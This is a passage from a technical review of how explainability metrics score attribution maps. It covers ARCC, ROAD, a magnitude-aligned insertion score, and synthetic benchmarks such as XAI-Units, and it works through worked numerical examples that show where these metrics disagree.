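$$\text{ARCC} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{Coh}} + \dfrac{1}{1-\text{Com}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{ROAD}}}$$

This formula needs a rule for negative ROAD scores, such as the slightly negative removal scores in Baer and colleagues' experiments. With a coherency of 0.9, a complexity of 0.3 and a ROAD of −0.5, it gives 5.6, although the maximum should be 1. Counting negative values as zero would fix this.

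To show what ARCC adds, every value in a Grad-CAM++ map was raised to the power 1/8. This raises 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.01 to 0.56, so a faint background becomes bright, but the order of the pixels stays the same. ROAD stayed at 0.71, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. If coherency was close to 1 both times, these figures imply that the map's average value rose from about 0.17 to about 0.58.

The demonstration proves that ROAD ignores size, but not that ARCC measures it correctly, because its complexity term favours darker maps without consulting the network or a reference answer. Raising the original map to the power 8 instead would blacken everything except the peaks and could push ARCC up to 0.88, even if the network used the darkened areas. Noise mass has a similar weakness, but it at least compares the weight on relevant features with that on irrelevant ones.

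ARCC's bias toward contrast also affects the second half of the study, which tries to sharpen the blurry maps. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that a dermatologist may need to examine the border of a mole, which a coarse map cannot show. Earlier layers have finer grids, such as 56 by 56, but their maps are noisy. RefineCAM stretches the maps from several layers to the size of the image and multiplies them, so a pixel stays bright only if it is bright in all of them. RefineCAM raised ARCC in 13 of 20 combinations of method and network, but on Swin-Tiny, a transformer, it lowered ARCC for four of the five methods.

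They also tried the geometric mean of the layers' maps, which is the N-th root of the product for N layers. Plain multiplication scored higher for four of the five methods, for example 0.63 against 0.57 with Grad-CAM++ and 0.70 against 0.64 with Score-CAM. Taking a root preserves order, so both versions rank every pixel identically, and their ROAD scores can differ only through the random noise in the fill. Multiplication scores higher because it produces more contrast, as in the eighth-root example, and not because it filters out noise better, as they suggest.

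### Which score agrees with a known mask

Domeniconi and colleagues then tested the scores themselves. They placed small circles, squares and triangles, filled or in outline, on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Colour, size, angle and position were random. All six classes had the same mix of backgrounds, so the background could not reveal the class. The test images had backgrounds the networks had never seen. The networks classified about 99% of the images correctly.

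The researchers used ten attribution methods to explain the predictions of four networks. Five were class activation methods, and the others were LIME, DeepLIFT, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP. For each score, they calculated its correlation with the cosine similarity between the attribution map and the true mask. ARCC had the highest correlation and Average Drop the lowest.

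Cosine similarity is a questionable standard for this comparison because it also depends on contrast. Suppose 1% of the pixels are relevant, and a map gives them a value of 1 and all other pixels 0.1. The next table compares this map with two copies that rank the pixels in the same order, assuming a ROAD of 0.71 and a coherency of 1 for all three.

| Map | Background value | AUROC | ROAD | Complexity | Cosine similarity | ARCC |
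|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Power 1/8 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Power 8 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

Cosine similarity and ARCC rise and fall together here, while ROAD stays constant, so ROAD would correlate less well with cosine similarity even if it scored every ranking correctly. When the mask is small, any score that penalizes bright maps has this advantage, whether or not it depends on the network. Repeating the test with AUROC or average precision as the standard would show how much of ARCC's lead comes from rewarding maps that find the right pixels.

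A second test on FunnyBirds used a different standard, the average of three measures: whether an explanation includes the necessary parts of the bird, whether the importance it gives each part matches the change in output when that part is removed, and whether it highlights the right parts when the target class changes. ARCC and ROAD were statistically tied on this standard. Average Drop came last again, which is the study's best-supported finding because it holds on both datasets and agrees with the results from the fake maps.

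Two features of the setup limit what the test shows about ordinary class activation maps. The maps come from the earliest stage of each network, where they are finer and noisier than the usual 7 by 7 maps. The masks also mark the whole shape, although a network could tell a square from a circle by a single corner. High accuracy on unfamiliar backgrounds shows that the network relies on the shape, but not which of the shape's pixels it uses.

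### Removal scores that take size into account

Complexity penalizes bright maps regardless of the network. In *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* (IJCAI 2024), Walker, Simon and colleagues proposed a removal score that instead compares the size of the attributions with the network's response. They had observed that adding the same constant to every pixel of a crisp map makes it hazy but leaves its insertion and deletion scores unchanged.

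Their insertion score adds pixels to a blurred image in order of attribution and records two curves. MR_k is the network's confidence after k of N steps, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. DR_k is the share of the map's total attribution that belongs to the pixels inserted so far. The gap between the curves is a penalty:

$$\text{MAS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N} \text{MR}_k - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N} |\text{MR}_k - \text{DR}_k|$$

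Suppose three features raise the output by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A map with exactly these values has no penalty, and its score is (0 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 1)/3 = 0.83. Adding 0.5 to each value changes the second curve to 0, 0.44, 0.76 and 1. The penalty is then (0.16 + 0.14)/3 = 0.10, and the score falls to 0.73. Multiplying every value by ten doesn't change the score, because the second curve uses shares of the total.

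On a photograph of a warplane, the penalty reversed the order of two methods. A variant of Integrated Gradients had an insertion score of 0.992, and Guided Backpropagation, whose map was less noisy, had 0.975. Subtracting penalties of 0.183 and 0.067 lowered the scores to 0.809 and 0.908.

Unlike complexity, this penalty can also lower the score of a map that is too sharp. But confidence often rises quickly after a few pixels, as it must have done for the warplane, and then only a sharp map can match it. The score also handles redundancy badly. If either of two features is enough to produce the full output, SHAP gives each half the credit. Confidence reaches 1 after the first feature is added, but that feature has only half the attribution, so SHAP's map scores 0.75. A map that gives all the credit to one feature scores 1.00.

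Walker and colleagues ran three tests of the metric. In the first, adding constants changed their scores by 20% to 28% and left the older scores unchanged, as the formulas guarantee. The second measured how consistently a score ranks three methods across images, using an agreement coefficient that is 1 when the ranking is always the same. For ResNet-101 on ImageNet, their scores raised the coefficient from 0.48 to 0.63 for insertion and from 0.38 to 0.68 for deletion. On satellite images, the coefficient for insertion rose only from 0.02 to 0.16, so neither version ranked the methods consistently.

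Consistency is a weak argument here because the methods chosen for comparison produce maps that look very different, partly in how noisy they are. A score that measured only noise, without running the network, could rank the methods the same way on every image. Fresz and colleagues also propose using techniques from psychological testing to check the reliability of such metrics, but there too a consistent score may not be correct.

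Insertion normally starts from a blurred image, and deletion ends with a black one. The third test used random values or an average colour instead and compared the resulting rankings of methods. The new scores ranked the methods more consistently across these choices in all 24 comparisons. Part of this consistency is automatic, because the second curve depends only on the map, not on the fill.

Walker, Jha and Ewetz (2025), in *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers*, ask why researchers don't use quality metrics to generate attributions. If a method directly optimizes a metric, a high score on that metric is not independent evidence that its maps are right.

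### Order and size on medical scans

With real masks, the practical question is how often order and size lead to different choices. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) compares nine baselines for Integrated Gradients on chest X-rays, brain scans and manometry recordings, which show pressure in the oesophagus. It uses average precision, squared error and noise mass as metrics. The paper proposes using a generated healthy version of the patient's scan as the baseline, because black can itself be a symptom. In manometry, for example, low values can mean that the normal muscle contractions are missing.

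| Data | Baseline or map | Average precision | Squared error × 100 (lower is better) | Noise mass (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manometry | Healthy version (autoencoder) | 0.32 | 4.16 | 0.72 |
| Manometry | Black | 0.19 | 4.50 | 0.85 |
| Manometry | White | 0.15 | 4.55 | 0.88 |
| Manometry | Raw difference from healthy version | 0.33 | 5.88 | 0.87 |
| Chest X-ray | Healthy version (diffusion model) | 0.15 | 1.31 | 0.85 |
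| Chest X-ray | Healthy version (autoencoder) | 0.13 | 1.34 | 0.88 |
| Chest X-ray | White | 0.15 | 1.36 | 0.90 |
| Chest X-ray | Black | 0.12 | 1.52 | 0.92 |

On manometry, all three metrics rank the nine baselines in the same order, apart from one tie in noise mass. On chest X-rays, the white baseline ties for first on average precision but comes sixth on the other two metrics. On brain scans, the four healthy-version baselines lead on every metric, but their order changes under noise mass, where they differ very little (0.60 to 0.62, with standard errors of 0.01).

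Average precision and squared error conflict most clearly on a different kind of map. Geiger and colleagues also subtracted the healthy version from the scan and used the raw difference as the explanation, without using the classifier's gradients. On manometry, this map had both the highest average precision and the highest squared error of any they tested. It ranks the diseased region fairly well but gives too much weight to small changes that the generator made elsewhere, a problem that average precision alone would not have revealed.

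Squared error, however, barely separates the baselines. On manometry, the best and worst differ by 0.69 on the table's scale, with standard errors of about 0.3. Average precision ranges from 0.09 to 0.32, with standard errors of at most 0.02. Comparing methods on the same patients removes some of the uncertainty, but the small range suggests that squared error mostly measures something the baselines share, since maps that leave most of the diseased region dark all have nearly the same error there.

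The healthy-version baselines also have the same advantage as the true background colour in the colour-counting network, because the attribution is automatically zero wherever the generator leaves the scan unchanged. The masks show where the disease is, but the classifier may also use other parts of the scan.

Geiger and colleagues' check on removal scores points to the same gap. They took the map from the black baseline and set every value outside the mask to zero. By the mask's standard, the resulting map has no false attributions, so removal scores should have rated it among the best if they rewarded medically correct maps. They did not do so consistently, and the results changed with the replacement value. Geiger and colleagues could not tell whether the classifier uses tissue outside the marked region or the altered scans confuse it, so they disregarded removal scores when comparing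 the baselines.

### Text labels for neurons

Order and size also matter when the explanation is a text label, such as "pets", for a single unit of a network. The label gives the binary list (whether each input contains a pet), and the unit's activations give the graded one. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared metrics on units whose correct label is known, such as those in the last layer of a classifier. They measured how reliably each metric scored correct pairs of unit and label above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Pearson's correlation reached 0.88 and cosine similarity 0.87, ahead of average precision (0.84), F1 (0.81) and AUROC (0.77). F1 needs a cut-off to turn activations into yes or no, which Oikarinen and colleagues suggest loses useful information. Still, F1 passed both of their sanity checks, which test whether the score falls when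 half the inputs marked as containing the concept are unmarked, or when marking random extra inputs doubles the total. AUROC often failed the second check, because a few false marks among thousands of inputs hardly change it. Spearman's correlation scored only 0.09, because the order of the many inputs that neither activate the unit nor contain the concept dominates the result. Despite its high score, cosine similarity is very sensitive to a unit's average activation, much as it is to a bright background in a heat map.

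## Known effects: when per-feature agreement compares different quantities

Methods estimate different quantities, as the loan example showed, so a reference answer can be exact for every feature and still be the wrong standard for a particular method. In the simpler model f = 3a + b, at a = 0.1 and b = 2, the gradient is (3, 1) and the contributions, measured from zero, are (0.3, 2). Both are exact, but they rank the features in opposite orders.

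Suppose the model also has three inputs that it ignores. Scoring the gradient against the contributions then gives the following:

| Metric | Gradient scored against contributions |
|---|---|
| Top-2 overlap | 1.00 |
| AUROC | 1.00 |
| Spearman, all five features | 0.88 |
| Spearman, a and b only | −1.00 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.45 |
| Mean squared error | 1.66 |

The mismatch doesn't lower top-2 overlap or AUROC because both lists rank a and b above the unused inputs. Spearman's correlation over all five features is high only because the three unused inputs tie at the bottom of both lists. A difference in units doesn't explain the low cosine similarity, because even with the best possible multiplier, the gradient's squared error is 79% of that of an all-zeros explanation. If the gradient were the reference instead, the contributions would get the same low cosine similarity.

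### Four quantities from one formula

Koenen and Wright blame this mismatch for much of the reported disagreement between methods, and sort the methods into four groups by what they estimate. Their first example is the formula with a squared term mentioned earlier:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3^2 + x_4 + \text{noise}$$

Here x₁ averages 0, x₂ averages 2, x₃ is spread evenly between −1 and 2, and x₄ is 1 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. The next table shows one case worked out by hand, assuming a network that has learned the formula perfectly.

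| Quantity | Methods that aim at it | x₁ = 1 | x₂ = 2 | x₃ = 1.5 | x₄ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at the input | Gradient, SmoothGrad | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Contribution from zero | Input times gradient, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 1 | 2 | 2.25 | 1 |
| Contribution from a chosen baseline, here the average case | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Contribution relative to the average prediction | DeepSHAP, expected gradients | 1 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.6 |

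LRP passes the output back through the network layer by layer, and expected gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines. In this case, x₂ is the second most important feature when measured from zero but contributes nothing when measured from its average.

Koenen and Wright reject gradients as a reference for any method in the last three rows. Those methods try to divide the output, or its difference from a baseline, among the features. In a weighted sum, a feature's correct share is its weight times its value, minus a constant that depends on the baseline, but the gradient gives only the weight. In the opening example, the contributions add up to the output of 2.3, while the gradient adds up to 4, which is not a quantity the model computed. Koenen and Wright were criticizing a 2021 benchmark by Guidotti that scored explanations by their similarity to gradients.

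### Matching effects across cases

To test the methods, Koenen and Wright generated outcomes by adding up the separate effects of 12 features plus noise. The effects were linear, piecewise linear or discontinuous, or depended on categories. For each setting, they trained 200 networks and explained 1,000 test cases per network. For each feature, they then computed the Pearson correlation between its true effects and its attributions across the test cases.

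This differs from the correlations earlier in the report, which compared the features within one explanation. Correlating across cases removes any constant shift or change of scale in a feature's attributions. For x₃ in the table, the last three rows are x₃², x₃² − 0.25 and x₃² − 1, so they all correlate perfectly with the true effect. Input times gradient would also get a perfect score, even though it would give 2x₃², twice the correct value.

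Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with an average baseline had consistently high correlations, as did the Shapley-based methods. Input times gradient came close to them on linear effects but did much worse on nonlinear ones. For continuous features, the gradient and SmoothGrad had correlations scattered around zero. This is expected for linear effects, because the slope stays constant while the contribution changes. For binary features, their correlations were often strongly negative. Koenen and Wright suspect that the networks behave oddly between 0 and 1. The metric would exaggerate any such oddity, because if the slope depends only on a binary feature, the slope's correlation with the effect is exactly 1 or −1, however small the difference in slope.

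As with the generated tables earlier, a good method could look bad if the network missed an effect. This was hardly a concern for linear effects, where the networks explained 91% to 92% of the variation in the outcome. If every effect has a variance of about 1, the noise means that no network could explain more than 12/13, or 92%. For discontinuous effects, the networks explained only 57% to 60%. The Shapley-based methods still matched those effects well on the same networks, so the networks cannot be the main reason that input times gradient failed.

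In a further experiment, four features had a coefficient of 0.1, four had 0.4 and four had 1. When the effects are linear, each of the weakest features accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in the outcome, and a network can easily fail to learn such a small effect. Koenen and Wright therefore expected even a good method to match weak effects less closely. The Shapley-based methods did best on the weak and medium effects.

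They conclude that different baselines cause most of the disagreement between the methods, which mostly agree once the baseline is taken into account. Standardizing the data helps because it moves each feature's average to zero, which makes the zero baseline and the average baseline identical. The conclusion holds for how attributions vary from case to case. It is less reassuring for someone reading a single explanation, where x₂ has a value of either 2 or 0 and the correlation hides the difference.

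### The gradient does well on the coarse test

Koenen and Wright also ran a coarse test. They used 20 features, of which 10 affected the outcome, and counted how many of those 10 were among the 10 largest absolute attributions in each case. They call the score F1, but because both sets contain 10 features, it equals top-10 overlap, and its chance level is 0.50. They averaged the results over 500 repetitions and varied the amount of training data.

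The gradient had failed the correlation test, but it was nearly perfect at picking out the relevant features for linear effects and categories, even in networks trained on little data. It also did very well on nonlinear effects, where only the Shapley-based methods did better, and only with large training sets. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with an average baseline had nearly matched the Shapley-based methods on correlation, but were clearly worse at picking out the relevant features.

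The coarse test has a mismatch of its own. Its mask marks the features that matter across the whole dataset, while a contribution describes one case. A feature with a large weight contributes almost nothing when its value is close to the baseline. Suppose that every feature follows a standard bell curve, that relevant features have a weight of 1, and that the network has wrongly learned a weight of 0.05 for the irrelevant ones. The gradient always ranks the relevant features first. Exact contributions put a relevant feature below an irrelevant one in

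$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(0.05) \approx 3\%$$

of pairs, and in 13% if the wrongly learned weight is 0.2. Contribution methods therefore lose points on this test for describing the case correctly. Koenen and Wright accept that the size of an attribution in one case cannot show which feature is more important overall.

### XAI-Units: the order of removal

Lee and colleagues built XAI-Units, released in June 2025, to test one kind of model behaviour at a time, like unit tests in software. The tests below score explanations by their mean squared error against reference values, most of which come from resetting features to zero. They don't include the plain gradient, so the mismatch from the opening example does not arise.

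The next table gives the errors on the hand-set networks. Shapley sampling averages over random orders of revealing the features, and KernelSHAP estimates the same Shapley values by fitting a weighted sum.

| Test | Integrated Gradients | Input times gradient | Shapley sampling | KernelSHAP | LIME (linear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.470 | 0.179 |
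| One feature sets another's weight | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.128 | 0.099 |
| A zero value is meaningful | 0.000 | 11.899 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Logical "and" | 0.000 | 0.094 | 0.010 | 0.355 | 0.064 |
| Logical "or" | 0.000 | 3.287 | 0.010 | 0.352 | 0.064 |

Every method passes the weighted-sum test, where they all estimate the same contributions, measured from zero. Input times gradient fails badly on the tests of a meaningful zero and logical "or", probably because, as Lee and colleagues suggest, a gradient only describes behavior near the input. Some of the other errors reflect a choice in how the reference answers are defined.

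For the test in which one feature sets another's weight, Lee and colleagues give the example of a credit score where the importance of salary depends on whether the client is young or old. Suppose salary is 2 and its weight is 3 for older clients and 1 for younger ones, so an older client scores 6. The reference resets salary first, which takes the output from 6 to 0, and then age, which changes nothing, so salary gets 6 and age gets 0. If age were reset first, the output would fall from 6 to 2 and then to 0, giving age 4 and salary 2. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives salary 4 and age 2. Exact Shapley values would therefore be marked wrong under either order, so Shapley sampling's error of 0.073 does not show that it estimated Shapley values poorly.

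The cancellation test uses the opposite order. In Lee and colleagues' example, a normal temperature is no longer reassuring if the patient has taken a fever drug. Suppose temperature alone adds 1 to the output and the drug cancels that effect. The reference resets the drug first, so it assigns −1 to the drug and +1 to temperature. The Shapley values are −0.5 and +0.5, and Integrated Gradients gives both features 0 on the hand-set network. By this arithmetic, exact Shapley values should have a quarter of Integrated Gradients' error, or 0.044, which is close to the 0.055 measured for Shapley sampling. If the reference had reset temperature first, both reference values would be 0 and Integrated Gradients would match them exactly.

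The chosen order makes sense because an explanation with two zeros hides the conflict that the test is meant to expose. But the test then measures whether a method makes conflicts visible, which is narrower than correctness. For "and" and "or", the reference divides the change equally among the features that would have to change, as the Shapley value does. A method's total across the benchmark therefore mixes several rules for dividing credit.

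KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling aim at the same values, but KernelSHAP's error on the cancellation test is more than eight times as large. The error probably comes from using too few combinations of features, which is a fair reason to give an explanation a lower score. Lee and colleagues blame the linear fit for KernelSHAP's poor results on nonlinear models, but Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that the fit gives exact Shapley values for any model if it uses every combination.

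On trained networks, the ranking on the salary-type test changes. Shapley sampling has an error of 0.074 and Integrated Gradients 0.084, so the perfect score of Integrated Gradients depended on how Lee and colleagues had built the network.

### Graded answers for images, time series and tables

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (September 2026) takes its reference values from the trained model. For images, the researchers remove a part from a black-and-white FunnyBirds silhouette and assign the resulting drop in the model's output to every pixel of that part. For time series, they trace each bird's outline and record its distance from the centre. Removing a part changes a section of the series, and they assign the drop in output to that section. To keep the altered inputs familiar to the model, they include birds with missing parts in the training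 data, extending an earlier scheme to these silhouettes and time series.

Two of their three measures are the similarity score and the Kullback–Leibler divergence described earlier for time series. For a map e and a reference g that each add up to 1, the formulas are

$$\text{SIM} = \sum_j \min(e_j, g_j), \qquad \text{KL} = \sum_j g_j \log\Big(\frac{g_j}{e_j + \varepsilon} + \varepsilon\Big)$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The remaining measure, AUC-Borji, works like AUROC but compares the relevant pixels with randomly drawn ones. If those draws can include relevant pixels, even a perfect mask scores below 1. When 20% of pixels are relevant, for instance, the limit is 0.90.

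The measures can conflict. Suppose four of ten features matter, with reference shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. One map gives each of the four 0.25, and another gives all its weight to the first. The example uses AUROC in place of AUC-Borji and sets ε to one millionth.

| Map | Similarity | KL divergence (lower is better) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over the four relevant features | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
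| Everything on the most important feature | 0.70 | 3.20 | 0.63 |

The second map does better on similarity because it puts more weight where most of the weight belongs. The first map, which misses nothing, does better on the other two measures. The second map's divergence also depends on ε and falls to about 1.1 if ε is 0.001.

The published results for images show a similar conflict:

| Method | Similarity | KL divergence (lower is better) | AUC-Borji |
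|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 1.905 | 0.510 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 1.895 | 0.555 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 1.903 | 0.500 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 1.915 | 0.573 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 1.551 | 0.848 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 1.217 | 0.932 |

LIME ranks last on similarity and first on the other two metrics. The image segments that LIME and KernelSHAP used separated the bird from the background. LIME therefore finds the bird but divides the weight incorrectly among the bird's parts.

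The similarity scores of the gradient-based methods may be misleading. Integrated Gradients has a standard deviation of 0.430 across images, close to the maximum of 0.485 for scores between 0 and 1 with its average. It must have scored high on a large minority of images and near 0 on most of the rest. Yet close matches on so many images should have raised its AUC-Borji well above 0.51. The model's output may have hardly changed on those images, which would leave both the map and the reference flat and give a similarity of 1 but an AUC of 0.5.

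The three measures mostly agree on the time series. All three rank RISE first and LIME second, and similarity and divergence rank all five methods identically. Similarity and divergence also rank the six methods identically on tabular data, where AUC-Borji was not used.

### A reference that is nearly a gradient

On tables, the gradient has a similarity of 0.980, compared with 0.642 for Integrated Gradients and 0.560 for LIME. But here the researchers define the reference differently. Each table has three features that range from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and a feature's importance is the drop in the output when its value falls by one step. For such a small step, the drop is almost exactly 0.01 times the slope. Once the importance values are scaled to add up to 1, the reference is practically the gradient, which Koenen and Wright reject as a reference for methods that split up an output.

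The model's label depends on whether this sum exceeds 0.6:

$$0.5\sin\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\big) + 0.25\sin\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\big) + 0.125\sin\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\big)$$

At x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.5), the sum is 0.76. Measured from zero, features 1, 2 and 3 contribute 65%, 23% and 12% of it. But the sine curve is almost flat at 0.9, so lowering feature 1 by one step changes the sum little, and the reference shares are about 23%, 51% and 26%. Feature 1 drops from first to last, and an exact split of the sum has a similarity of only 0.58 with the reference. The low scores of Integrated Gradients and other contribution methods may therefore be weak evidence about their accuracy.

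The one-step reference needs no baseline and never creates an impossible input, and it is a good standard for methods that measure sensitivity. For the images, however, the researchers removed whole parts, which measures something closer to a contribution. They conclude that the quality of explanations depends strongly on the type of data, but the quantity measured by the reference changed along with the data. Resetting each table feature to zero and scoring the same explanations again would separate the two causes.

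### When a per-feature comparison is fair

Sarpong and Commey propose a check to run before reporting that two methods disagree. The researcher first confirms that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compares their baselines and value functions, and then measures each method's approximation error against a run with more compute. Only a difference that remains after these steps counts as a substantive disagreement.

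A value function defines what counts as the model's output when only some features are known. Two methods that draw missing values from the same data can still disagree because they use different value functions. Suppose that f = a and that b is an exact copy of a which the model ignores. Both average 0 and now equal 2. If missing features are filled in independently of the known ones, the Shapley values are 2 for a and 0 for b. If they are filled in with values consistent with the known features, knowing b reveals a, so each gets 1. The first result suits an engineer checking which column the model reads, while the second treats both columns as carrying the same information.

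Sarpong and Commey's general principle also requires the same path and the same perturbations. Taken literally, that would rule out nearly all comparisons between families of methods, since Integrated Gradients follows a path and the Shapley value does not. A less strict rule is enough for models that simply add up separate effects, because exact Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree there if they share an output and a baseline, so any difference between them is an error. When features interact, the values also depend on the rule for dividing credit. A benchmark can include a separate reference for each rule, or score only the total for each interacting group. In the salary example, the total is 6 under both orders of removal and under the Shapley value. In the cancellation example, the total is 0, so a group score would miss the conflict that Lee and colleagues wanted to expose.

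A fair test also needs reference values for the quantity each method estimates, which is the slope for gradients and the contribution from the stated baseline for Integrated Gradients. Evaluators should compute these values from the model or confirm that the model follows the rule that generated the data. For categories stored in several columns, they should first add up the columns' attributions, as Koenen and Wright did.

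Whether the test should rescale an explanation depends on what the method's values are meant to represent. If they are supposed to add up to a change in the output, the test should compare them as they are. If the method has no fixed units, the test can allow one multiplier for the whole explanation, as in the earlier formula that linked squared error to cosine similarity. The multiplier must not be negative. With a reference of (2, −1, 0), a negative multiplier would turn the reversed explanation (−4, 2, 0) into a perfect match. The test should not shift the values either, because rescaling (2, −1, 0) to run from 0 to 1 gives (1, 0, 0.33), which puts the irrelevant feature above one that lowered the output. Using a separate multiplier for each feature, as a correlation across cases effectively does, would hide errors in the order of features within a case.

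The reference should treat signs the same way the method does. A signed method needs a signed reference. A method that reports only sizes, such as the absolute gradient, needs absolute values, and a method that shows only positive evidence, such as Grad-CAM, needs the positive part of the reference. Sarpong and Commey recommend in their reporting checklist that studies state whether they took absolute values of the attributions or normalized, clipped or smoothed them, because readers cannot tell from a finished heat map which kind of reference to use.
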